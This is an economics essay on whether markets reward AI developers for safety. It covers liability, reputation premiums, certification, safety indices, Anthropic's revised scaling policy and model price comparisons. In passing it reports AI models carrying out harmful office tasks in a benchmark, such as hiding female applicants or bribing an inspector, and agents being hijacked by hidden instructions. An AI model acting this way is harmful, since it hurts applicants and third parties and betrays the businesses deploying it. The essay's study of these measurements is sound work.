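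How much less data the newcomer needs than the established company depends on the size of the established company's dataset. Using an estimate of how quickly language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the newcomer needs about as much data as its rival when the rival's dataset is small. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the rival's data raises the newcomer's requirement only about 5.6 times, and beyond that range further increases hardly raise it. The newcomer's advantage disappears quickly if the two companies' safety standards converge. Each time the performance gap caused by the difference in standards halves, the newcomer needs at least roughly eight times as much data.

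A large developer needs this kind of safety margin because it is well known. The margin earns no premium and makes it easier for smaller rivals to compete. California's law has a similar effect because its heaviest duties fall only on large developers. Jagadeesan and colleagues see a benefit for competition but warn of "a race to the bottom for safety" among the newcomers. However, their model leaves out downstream firms, the customers with the clearest financial reason to pay for a safer product.

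### Why harm to outsiders drops out of the bargain

In Tsoy's model, a downstream firm pays for safety only to avoid costs it would otherwise bear. If a criminal uses the travel agency's chatbot to write convincing scam emails, the victims bear most of the loss. They don't help negotiate the access fee, and neither company gains by bringing up their losses. The agency's target therefore stays at 10 whether the harm to strangers is zero or ten times the harm to the agency.

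Tsoy shows in another appendix how to add uncompensated harm to the calculation. The appendix covers only harm to consumers, but the same term works for anyone hurt by accidents. If this harm is as large as the accident costs that the sixteen firms bear, and training reduces both at the same rate, the best level of safety for everyone rises from 9.4 to about 12.9. If it is ten times as large, the best level is about 30. Harm that training can't prevent is an exception, because safety work makes the product cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of it and more of these accidents happen.

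The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats harm to third parties as a market failure and adds that competition makes developers trade safety against speed. Some of the harm also falls on the firm responsible. A bank whose chatbot helped fraudsters would get bad press, and Tsoy counts lost reputation and regulatory penalties among a firm's accident costs. But this happens only if someone traces the harm to the firm, which is much harder for a pathogen than for a bad answer about a refund.

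A safeguard that protects outsiders can even lower the developer's fee. Suppose a filter against dangerous biology questions also blocks enough legitimate ones to make the model worth $50,000 less to each of the sixteen firms. With equal bargaining power, the developer's total fees fall by half the combined loss, or $400,000, and the developer also pays for the filter.

When the law made the developer do more to prevent everyday errors, the firms cut their own work. But they do little or no work to protect strangers, so they have little or nothing to cut there, and whatever the law makes the developer add is a real increase in safety.

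### What liability changes

Liability can make the companies' bargain reflect outsiders' losses by making one of the companies pay for them. In Tsoy's main model the developer is never liable for accidents, but an appendix relaxes this assumption. If the law only moves existing liability from the downstream firms to the developer, safety and profits stay the same. The developer raises its fee to cover the expected claims, and the firms can afford the increase because they no longer pay those claims.

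If new liability lets victims who previously got nothing sue, and their claims double the cost of preventable accidents, the target in the worked case rises from 10 to about 14. In this version, the developer has a stake in how careful its customers are, so it negotiates with each firm over the firm's safety work as well as the fee. The formulas imply that the developer's own contribution still doesn't change as long as the firms are topping it up. A law that makes the developer pay can therefore increase its customers' safety work without increasing the developer's.

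Liability can also reduce investment in safety if much of the harm is unavoidable. Claims for harm that training could not prevent make the product more expensive to supply, so firms sell less and have less reason to invest. Suppose new liability raises the cost of preventable accidents by a tenth, while unavoidable claims take up a fifth of the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost of serving one. The target then falls from 10 to about 9.4.

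The claim that it doesn't matter which company is liable depends on both being able to pay. A small downstream firm might go bankrupt after a serious accident, so it has little reason to pay for preventing one. Making the developer liable as well would then make the two companies take into account a cost that both had been able to ignore.

A developer can lose only what it owns. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, twice its cost. But a developer with $10 billion in assets would save at most $10 million a year in expected claims, so it would lose money by installing the safeguard. Insurance could cover more of the damage, but it would encourage caution only if safer developers paid lower premiums.

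An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them liable. In the expert's view, these "privatized profits but socialized harms" push every developer to hurry and to spend too little on safety. The expert adds that reckless developers also endanger their rivals' employees. Those employees therefore have a personal reason to want every developer to be careful, but this doesn't help a developer recover the cost of being careful alone.

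## Whether buyers can tell a safer product from a compliant one

The developer and the travel agency could bargain over safety because both knew how safe the model was. The purchasing manager, who has two similar demonstrations and two statements of compliance, does not know how safe either agent is. Each seller also has a strong incentive to describe its own agent as the safer one.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how better products can disappear from a market when buyers can't identify them. Suppose a safer AI agent costs its developer 10 a year per customer and a merely compliant one costs 6, while buyers would value them at 12 and 7. If half the agents on sale are the safer kind and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, 9.50. That doesn't cover the cost of the safer agent, so its sellers withdraw,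 and buyers then offer no more than 7. Unlike someone selling a used car, whose quality is already fixed, an AI developer chooses how much safety to supply, so it would never spend the extra 4 in the first place.

### When faults come to light

Buyers discover some faults by using a product and never discover others, and AI safety faults include both kinds. Economists call qualities that a buyer can't judge even after use *credence* qualities, a term that Darby and Karni introduced in 1973 with car repairs as their example.

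| Failure | How the customer finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | The agent declines a legitimate request | Within days |
| Wrong payments | Suppliers complain or the accounts don't balance | Within weeks |
| Leaked files | Someone finds the files elsewhere | After months, or never |
| Hidden instructions hijack the agent | An attack succeeds | Perhaps after years without one |
| Help with a pathogen | Investigators trace an attack to the model | Almost never |

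Customers notice in the first week that a misuse filter refuses some legitimate requests, but they may never see its benefit. This is unfortunate for safety measures that protect third parties.

Even visible faults can take years to compare. Suppose the safer agent sends one payment in 2,000 to the wrong account and the compliant one sends one in 1,000. A customer would have to put about 24,000 payments through each, producing roughly 12 errors against 24, before the difference stood out clearly from chance. At 500 payments a month through each agent, that takes four years, and by then both developers will probably have replaced their models.

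Large customers can judge products better than small ones because they can run more extensive tests. A bank, for example, can run 24,000 dummy payments in a test system. Choi and Peitz assume in their model of suppliers' reputations that big industrial firms can often judge a supplier's quality when small end users cannot. Word of mouth also helps. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) finds that even when buyers can judge quality only roughly after use, better sellers end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and recommendations bring in others. But a bank has no reason to test whether an AI model gives help with pathogens, and satisfied customers can't recommend a safeguard they never saw working.

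### The price of a reputation

A developer can earn something from safety that buyers discover late if it expects to still be selling to them then. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) calculates how much. Each year a seller chooses a quality q, which costs c(q) per customer. Buyers can't see q, so they judge the seller by the quality it delivered the year before. The law forbids quality below q0. Buyers can trust that a product meets this minimum without knowing the seller's reputation, so competition pushes the price of minimum-quality products down to c(q0). The model also includes r, the return that a seller forgoes on its money before buyers learn the true quality.

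A seller with a good name can exploit it by charging the full price p, delivering the minimum and leaving the market before word gets around. This earns p − c(q0) once. An honest seller earns p − c(q) every year, and that stream is worth (1 + r)/r times as much today. Honesty therefore pays if

(1 + r)/r × [p − c(q)] ≥ p − c(q0)

which rearranges to

p ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q0)]

New sellers stop the price from going any higher. A newcomer has no record, so in its first year it must deliver quality q for the price of the minimum, at a loss of c(q) − c(q0). Later profits have to repay that loss. If they more than repaid it, newcomers would keep arriving until the price fell, so in the end

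p = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q0)]

If the safer agent costs 10 to make, the compliant one costs 6, and interest is 10%, the safer agent sells for 10.40. That is 4.40 more than the compliant agent, of which 4 covers the extra cost and 0.40 is the premium for reputation. A seller who passed off a compliant agent as the safer one would make 4.40 once, which is worth the same as the 0.40 a year, starting now, that an honest seller earns forever. Sellers in this market recover only the cost of safety and of earning their customers' trust.

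The premium grows quickly if buyers are slow to discover a product's quality. An earlier version of the paper, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), shows that a delay of n years replaces 1 + r with (1 + r)^n. With a five-year delay and r at 10%, (1 + r)^n is 1.61, so the premium is 0.61 × 4, or about 2.44. The 1980 version also covers faults that buyers discover only by chance, and gives safety features as an example of something they may not detect even after purchase. For such faults, r is divided by the yearly chance of discovery.

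| When buyers learn the truth | Premium for reputation | Price of the safer agent |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 0.40 | 10.40 |
| After five years | 2.44 | 12.44 |
| 10% chance each year | 4.00 | 14.00 |
| 1% chance each year | 40.00 | 50.00 |

Buyers have to be willing to pay these prices. In the example, they value the compliant agent at 7 and buy it for 6, a gain of 1. They will pay at most 11 for the safer agent, because a higher price would leave them with a smaller gain. That allows a premium of 1.00, which is enough only if buyers find out within about two years and four months whether the agent is really safer. The customer counting wrong payments needed four years, so that premium would be too small.

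Much of a model's safety depends on training that the developer finishes before release. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, considers sellers who set quality only once, and finds that they choose lower quality than they would if buyers could see it.

Raising the minimum standard lowers the premium because a developer saves less by cheating. If meeting the minimum costs 8 instead of 6, the premium falls from 0.40 to 0.20 with a one-year delay, and from 2.44 to 1.22 with a five-year delay. Customers who want the safer agent gain, but some who preferred the cheapest version can no longer buy it. A developer that already has a good reputation also loses, because the value of that reputation falls from 4.40 to 2.20 per customer.

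This works only if the legal minimum covers the quality that buyers can't see. A careless developer pays about as much as a careful one to write the documents that California requires, so requiring them hardly changes how much a developer could save by skimping on testing that buyers can't see. California's ban on materially false statements does make cheating riskier. Its incident reports go to the state, and would help buyers learn of problems sooner only if buyers saw the reports soon afterwards.

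Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) relies on the same threat of lost future sales but differs in how sellers give up the profit. Shapiro's newcomers do so in advance, by selling good products cheaply until buyers trust them. Klein and Leffler's sellers compete it away by spending on things that would be worthless if their customers left, such as brand advertising. This spending gives buyers some assurance, because a seller that cheated would lose what it had spent. The biggest investments in AI give much less assurance, because a developer that lost its customers' trust could still rent its data centres to a rival.

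### Certificates and the threshold problem

An outside inspector could shorten the delay by testing the product and publishing the result, but it may profit more by publishing less. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) finds that a certifier with no rival would choose to reveal as little as it can. Suppose AI agents range evenly in value from 0 to 10 and each developer knows the value of its own. The certifier tests the agent of every developer that pays, but publishes only a list of its clients. Buyers assume that any unlisted agent is the worst, so every developer pays to be listed. A listed agent then sells for the average value, 5, and the certifier can charge nearly all of that. If it published exact values instead, developers with weak agents wouldn't pay, and its most profitable fee would bring in only 1.25 per developer, averaged over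 all developers. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

Most real certifiers reveal that a product met some threshold, which is a little more than a client list reveals. Suppose that meeting the threshold costs 8 per customer, and a cautious developer spends 10. With a *pass-or-fail certificate*, buyers can't distinguish its agent from one that barely passed, so both sell for the same price and the cautious developer is 2 worse off per customer. Developers therefore aim for the threshold, or slightly above it if a failed audit would be expensive. The certificate can reward a safety margin above what regulation requires, but only up to the certifier's threshold.

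ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, has this problem and another one, because it covers how an organisation manages its AI work rather than how safe its products are. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor checks that this happens, usually with yearly visits and a full renewal every three years. The organisation decides which products to include, and can leave out some of the listed controls if it justifies the omission. The standard sets no maximum for wrong payments. Anthropic holds a certificate, and so do Amazon, Google and Microsoft for some of their AI services. A buyer can use it to rule out suppliers with no system at all, but not to choose between these four. (AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, adds tests of the product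 itself.)

### Grades and what they measure

Graded comparisons can reward every step of improvement, as hygiene grades do for restaurants. The best-known one for AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

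| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
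| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The overall grade can mislead a buyer. Meta ranks fourth overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher on current harms, which is probably the area closest to a customer's own concerns. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't check how they arrived at a grade. The index also grades companies rather than products, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

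Eighteen of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more. More disclosure may be worth encouraging, but the Future of Life Institute itself concludes that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy" for what companies do.

Tests of the models themselves are closer to what the purchasing manager needs, but a model may do well on a safety test because it is more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety scores with general ability across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with both ability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary upgrade as a safety advance. This may not matter to a customer who wants fewer wrong payments, but it should matter a great deal to a developer that paid for safety work, because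 a rival with a larger training budget can get the same score without doing any.

Newer comparisons suggest that some safety tests measure something other than ability. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates differed much more than one would expect if the test mainly reflected ability. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another project that found large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents. Open-weight models did worst, but they also tend to be less capable, so ability may explain part of that gap.

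FAR.AI's ranking makes third-party safety visible, but a payroll company still gains almost nothing by choosing the model that resists bioterrorists best.

Sometimes the developer can't tell how safe its product is either. Anthropic (2026) explains that it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, because its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies, including a large laboratory trial, also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

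### A promise that its maker can change

A developer that can't show its product is safe can promise to act carefully instead. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which became a model for other developers. The company said the policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short.

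Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company kept its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, but turned stronger measures it had promised to take alone into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding.

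Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. Anthropic also blames ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone.

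In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that honesty about these limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

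According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this is happening before governments have a durable replacement. Four companies moving in the same direction suggests a shared pressure. A pause mainly protects outsiders and reduces the developer's sales, so competition should make it one of the hardest safety margins to sustain.

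A few buyers valued the promise. In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an engineer says he felt let down after recommending the company by name, partly because of the pause commitment. This is one person's account, and he doesn't report switching suppliers.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning about the dangers, using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public, and quietly weakening its pledges. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, lists signatories who rarely agree about AI, from safety researchers to people who want to build it as fast as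 possible. A spokesperson said Anthropic had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement didn't stop investors from buying, but they were buying a share of future profits, and it is too early to know whether any customers will leave.

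The purchasing manager now has two expert verdicts that seem to conflict, since Anthropic also came first in the July index. David Krueger, one of the seven graders, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, both signed the statement. Their position is consistent if even the best developer isn't safe enough, and a C+ fits that view. But the manager only has to pick the better of two agents, and a verdict on the whole industry is little help with that choice.

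### What would make a promise credible

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies never depended on ironclad commitments. They were meant to push a company to prepare its safeguards in time, because falling short of its own standard would be embarrassing. How much embarrassment costs is hard to say, but Shapiro's numbers indicate how large a penalty would have to be. A developer that cheats saves 4 per customer each year. To deter it, the penalty for each year of cheating must be at least

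saving × (1 + r)^n / chance of discovery

where n is the number of years until discovery. If discovery is certain, the penalty is 4.40 after one year and 6.44 after five, and a developer that faced it could sell the safer agent at cost and still be believed. If there is only a 1% chance that anyone finds out after a year, the penalty has to be 440, or 44 times what the customer pays. Few companies could pay that across their whole business, so for well-hidden faults it makes more sense to raise the chance of discovery than the fine.

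Anthropic's policy provides for only limited outside checking. It requires outside review of a risk report only if the report omits important information and covers a model that could dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, and the company decides whether both conditions hold. An outside party also checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that would cost fairly little, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models. Outsiders could verify either of these much more easily than an "acceptable" level of risk.

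A safety promise also gives buyers little assurance if the developer can rewrite it more easily than keep it. Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy between April and July 2026. Revisions can strengthen or weaken a policy, but the company's board can approve one and publish it on the day it takes effect. A developer could fix this for safety measures that protect buyers by writing the promise into its contracts, with a refund if it lowers the standard. The same clause would do little for measures that protect third parties, since few customers would sue over a weaker pathogen filter that had never affected them.

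Promises that depend on competitors may last longer, because keeping them doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic now says it will delay its most capable models if necessary to match its rivals' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all the rivals with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they have. Auditors with access to every developer could supply that information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors publish only a list of companies that passed, a developer will still have no way to show buyers that it did more than pass.

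## What the prices of AI models show

If buyers could recognise the safer of two AI models and cared about the difference, the safer one should cost more. Developers publish their prices, so in principle anyone can check. The usual method is a *hedonic regression*, which economists have long used for computers and other products whose quality changes quickly. It compares the prices of many products with their measured features and estimates how much each feature adds to the price. For AI models it would look like this:

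log(price) = a + b × capability + c × speed + d × context length + s × safety + month effect

Context length is how much text a model can take in at once, and the month effect captures price changes that all models share. The coefficient s is the safety premium as a proportion of the price. Suppose safety is the share of attacks a model resists, measured in units of ten percentage points, and s is 0.05. A model that resists 70% of attacks would then cost about 5% more than an otherwise identical one that resists 60%, or $21 instead of $20.

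A price regression would be more useful with separate terms for safety that protects the buyer and safety that protects third parties. The economic models in the earlier sections predict a positive coefficient for buyer protections, such as making fewer wrong payments, and a coefficient near or below zero for third-party protections, such as a pathogen filter.

Even a positive s wouldn't prove that safety is profitable, because it might only cover the cost of extra checks. It could also be well below what buyers would pay, as in the two-seller example.

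### Why the safety term is hard to estimate

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) runs a similar regression, but with only capability and the month as explanatory variables. Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and matched it to 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year. Zhu's middle estimate is that a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs 2.3 times as much. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimate fell to 1.5 times, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

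A safety term, s, would be even less reliable than the estimated price of capability, because safety scores tend to rise with capability. Suppose buyers pay nothing for safety, the correlation between safety and capability is 0.7, and a fifth of the variation in measured capability is noise. The safety score then contains information about capability that the capability score misses, so s includes part of what buyers pay for capability. With Zhu's middle estimate, the regression would show a false premium of about 21% for each standard deviation of safety.

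There are also few developers to compare. Zhu's data cover 86 providers, but a company that hosts another company's model doesn't choose that model's safety training, and the AI Safety Index grades only nine developers. With nine developers, the correlation between grades and prices would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and even then it could reflect brand, technical support or other differences between companies.

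Posted prices rarely change once a model is on sale. Zhu finds that the prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year, and that nearly all of the improvement in value came from new models. A developer that strengthens a model's safeguards after release would therefore probably gain or lose customers before it changed the price.

Few large customers pay the list price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists half-price processing for work that can wait, much lower rates for text that a model has already processed, and possible volume discounts. A bank that values safety highly may pay for it in a private contract that researchers won't see.

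Finally, token prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compares two of Anthropic's models on a coding test. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but it averaged $6.72 a task, while Opus at its highest effort setting averaged $12.82 for a nearly identical score. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 a task and did slightly worse than at the setting below. Costs per task also change faster than token prices. Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A regression on token prices could therefore give s the wrong sign for a customer who cares about the total bill.

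### Prices and harmful actions across thirty models

A simpler comparison sets prices beside a measure of behaviour, without considering capability. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and asked them to do plainly wrong things, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter or bribing an inspector. It ran 194,400 trials in five languages, and another AI model judged whether each response carried out the harm. The prices below are per million tokens, combining one part input with three parts output.

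| Price | Models | Median rate of harmful actions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39% to 27.55% |
| $0.32 to $0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08% to 42.28% |
| $1.14 to $2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05% to 45.99% |
| Above $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.00% to 1.50% |

The most expensive group of models is clearly the safest, but safety does not rise steadily with price among the other groups. The cheapest group has a lower median for harmful actions than the two middle groups. Across all 30 models, the rank correlation between price and harmful actions is −0.378, so price rank accounts for only about 14% of the variation in safety rank.

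Some cheap models rarely carry out harmful requests. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B carried out 0.23% of them at $0.32, while the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 carried out 1.22% at $3.25. A low rate can also mean that a model does little of anything, and a customer would want to pay for one that also completes legitimate tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 0.28% of the harmful requests at $0.39 but completed only 51 of 110 legitimate tasks with the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both carried out none of the harmful requests, but Haiku completed 61 of the legitimate tasks and Gemini completed all 110.

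Expensive models tend to be more capable as well as safer, so buyers may be paying only for capability and getting the safety with it. The harms tested can also fall on both the buyer and other people. A biased hiring filter hurts applicants first, but the employer can be sued for it. The prices are those charged to developers who build on the models, so the study can't show whether a paid chatbot subscription is safer than a free one.

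### What the leading models cost now

The next table gives prices per million tokens. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's November list, and the GPT-6 prices from OpenAI's September list. The Gemini price is what Google Cloud has charged since 1 December. GLM and Qwen are open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper on safety filters for AI agents, lists their November prices on a hosting marketplace.

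The capability column shows scores reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Gemini ran at medium effort, which may understate its ability. The last column shows each developer's overall grade in the July AI Safety Index.

| Model | Input | Output | FrontierCode 2.0 | Developer's safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
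| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 42.8% | C (2.28) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 49.1% | C+ (2.66) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 45.5% | C+ (2.66) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | 41.1% | C (2.01) |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | – | D- (0.88) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $0.035 | $1.50 | – | D- (0.87) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | – | C+ (2.66) |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | – | C (2.28) |

The top four rows are roughly what one would expect if safety had no effect on price. The most expensive model has neither the best coding score nor the best grade. Opus and Gemini cost the same although their developers' grades differ by 0.65 points, and neither is clearly the more capable, since Opus wins on coding and Gemini wins by 11 points on a test of business workflows. (A broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives Fable 65, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Gemini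 59, according to Franzen.)

The developers with better grades charge more for their best models than the two Chinese developers, but open weights are an obvious alternative explanation. Anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Output from Anthropic's and OpenAI's small models, however, costs less than output from either Chinese model.

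A company's grade can't explain much of the variation in prices. Anthropic's output prices range from $0.50 to $40 under the same grade, and the price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on 1 December, when Google's introductory offer ended. This variation could easily hide a real safety premium of 5% or 10%. But the table does make a very large premium, such as a doubling of the price for the better-graded developer, hard to believe.

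### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing them looks like the experiment that the regression is meant to approximate. Fable is on general sale, and its safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models. Mythos is available only to security and life-science users whom Anthropic has vetted.

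Both models cost $8 for input and $40 for output, and their prices for fast mode and stored text are also the same. Anthropic sold the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at the same price too, $10 for input and $50 for output, and kept that price for version 5.1. So the safeguards have not changed the price in any of the three versions.

These prices don't show that customers are indifferent to safeguards. Suppose a company that tests banks' defences would pay $60 for Mythos. If Anthropic approves the company, it pays $40, and if Anthropic turns it down, it can't buy the model at any price. In both cases, the price doesn't reveal that the company would have paid $60. The people who would pay most for a model without safeguards may also include those the safeguards are meant to stop. For a clean comparison, Anthropic would have to sell both versions to anybody, which would defeat the purpose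 of the safeguards.

Approved customers have little reason to choose Fable for security work, since Mythos costs the same and blocks less of it. A payroll company would hardly notice the difference. Fable's customers also face burdens that aren't reflected in its token price, such as a default requirement to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

Other developers have charged more for their specialised security models.

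| Developer and period | Standard model, output price | Security version, output price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November | Fable 5.2, $40 | Mythos 5.2, $40 | 1 |
| Google, until 30 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, $10 | Carbon Cyber Permissive, $20 | 2 |
| Google, from 1 December | Gemini 4 Carbon, $20 | Carbon Cyber Permissive, $20 | 1 |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol, $20 | GPT-5.6 Cyber, $75 | 3.75 |

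Google's price gap came entirely from an introductory discount that the company did not extend to the permissive version. OpenAI's gap is harder to interpret because its standard model was also on promotion, and its cyber model may have had extra training or cost more to supply. But if any of that gap is a charge for looser limits, it is the opposite of a safety premium, because the customer is paying to have safeguards removed.

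The price lists contain one much cleaner comparison, although it concerns data protection rather than the model's behaviour. Anthropic charges 10% more to process a customer's data only in the United States. Google charges 10% more for Gemini 4 outside its global service, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing of its recent models. The model is the same and anyone eligible can buy either version, so the 10% is a real price for a protection that benefits the buyer. It is less clear how far it rewards a safety margin, because some customers need regional processing to comply with the law, and part of the 10% may cover higher costs. The three rivals also charge the same round figure, which suggests they are following a convention more than carefully measuring what customers would pay.

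### The price of a separate filter

A business can also buy some safety separately by running a second, smaller model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. *AgentDoG2* lists hosted prices of $0.02 per million input tokens and $0.06 per million output tokens for Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's open-weight filter for harmful content. For a request with 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the filter costs about $0.00008 if it reads all 4,000 tokens and writes a verdict of about 20.

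| Main model | Cost of the request | What the filter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.064 | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.032 | 0.25% |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.0086 | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0008 | 10% |

These shares are small because the filter is small and any host can offer it. Its price reflects the cost of computing, and buyers might value the protection at many times that. In the price data that Bonás and colleagues collected, an ordinary Llama model of the same size cost $0.02 and $0.05, so Meta's safety training adds almost nothing to what a host can charge. OpenAI's open-weight filter, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, cost a little over twice as much as the general model of the same size. The difference could be a premium for safety training, or fewer hosts may have been competing to supply the filter.

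An even cheaper safeguard is a short instruction to consider the ethics of a request and refuse harmful ones. Bonás and colleagues ran every scenario with and without this instruction. The models carried out 13.64% of the harmful requests without it and 2.76% with it. If the instruction is 100 tokens long, it adds $0.0004 to a request on Opus 5.5, and far less once the text is cached.

Cheap substitutes limit what a developer can charge for the same protection. A travel agency that can screen out offensive answers for a quarter of a percent of its bill won't pay 10% more for a model with built-in screening unless it works much better or saves a lot of trouble. A small filter is probably a poor substitute when an agent has to resist hidden instructions through a whole day's work, so any premium for safety that protects the buyer seems more likely there.

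### Who buys the cheaper models

If many businesses switched from the better-graded developers to cheaper models, that would suggest they valued the savings more than whatever safety they gave up. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looks for such a switch in the spending records of American companies that use Ramp's payment services. It counts customers of model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. The measure is imperfect because a company can use such a platform to run an American model.

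In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI used one of these platforms, up from 4.5% in January. Those businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI. Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Most seem to have added cheap models for some tasks and kept the expensive ones for others.

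Zhu has some evidence that buyers on the marketplace OpenRouter favor models that offer more capability for the money. Across 56 models with usage records there in 2025, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 86% over a year if every model counts equally, and by about 95% if models are weighted by use. The margins of error overlap, but the larger drop in the weighted figure suggests that use was heavier where value improved fastest.

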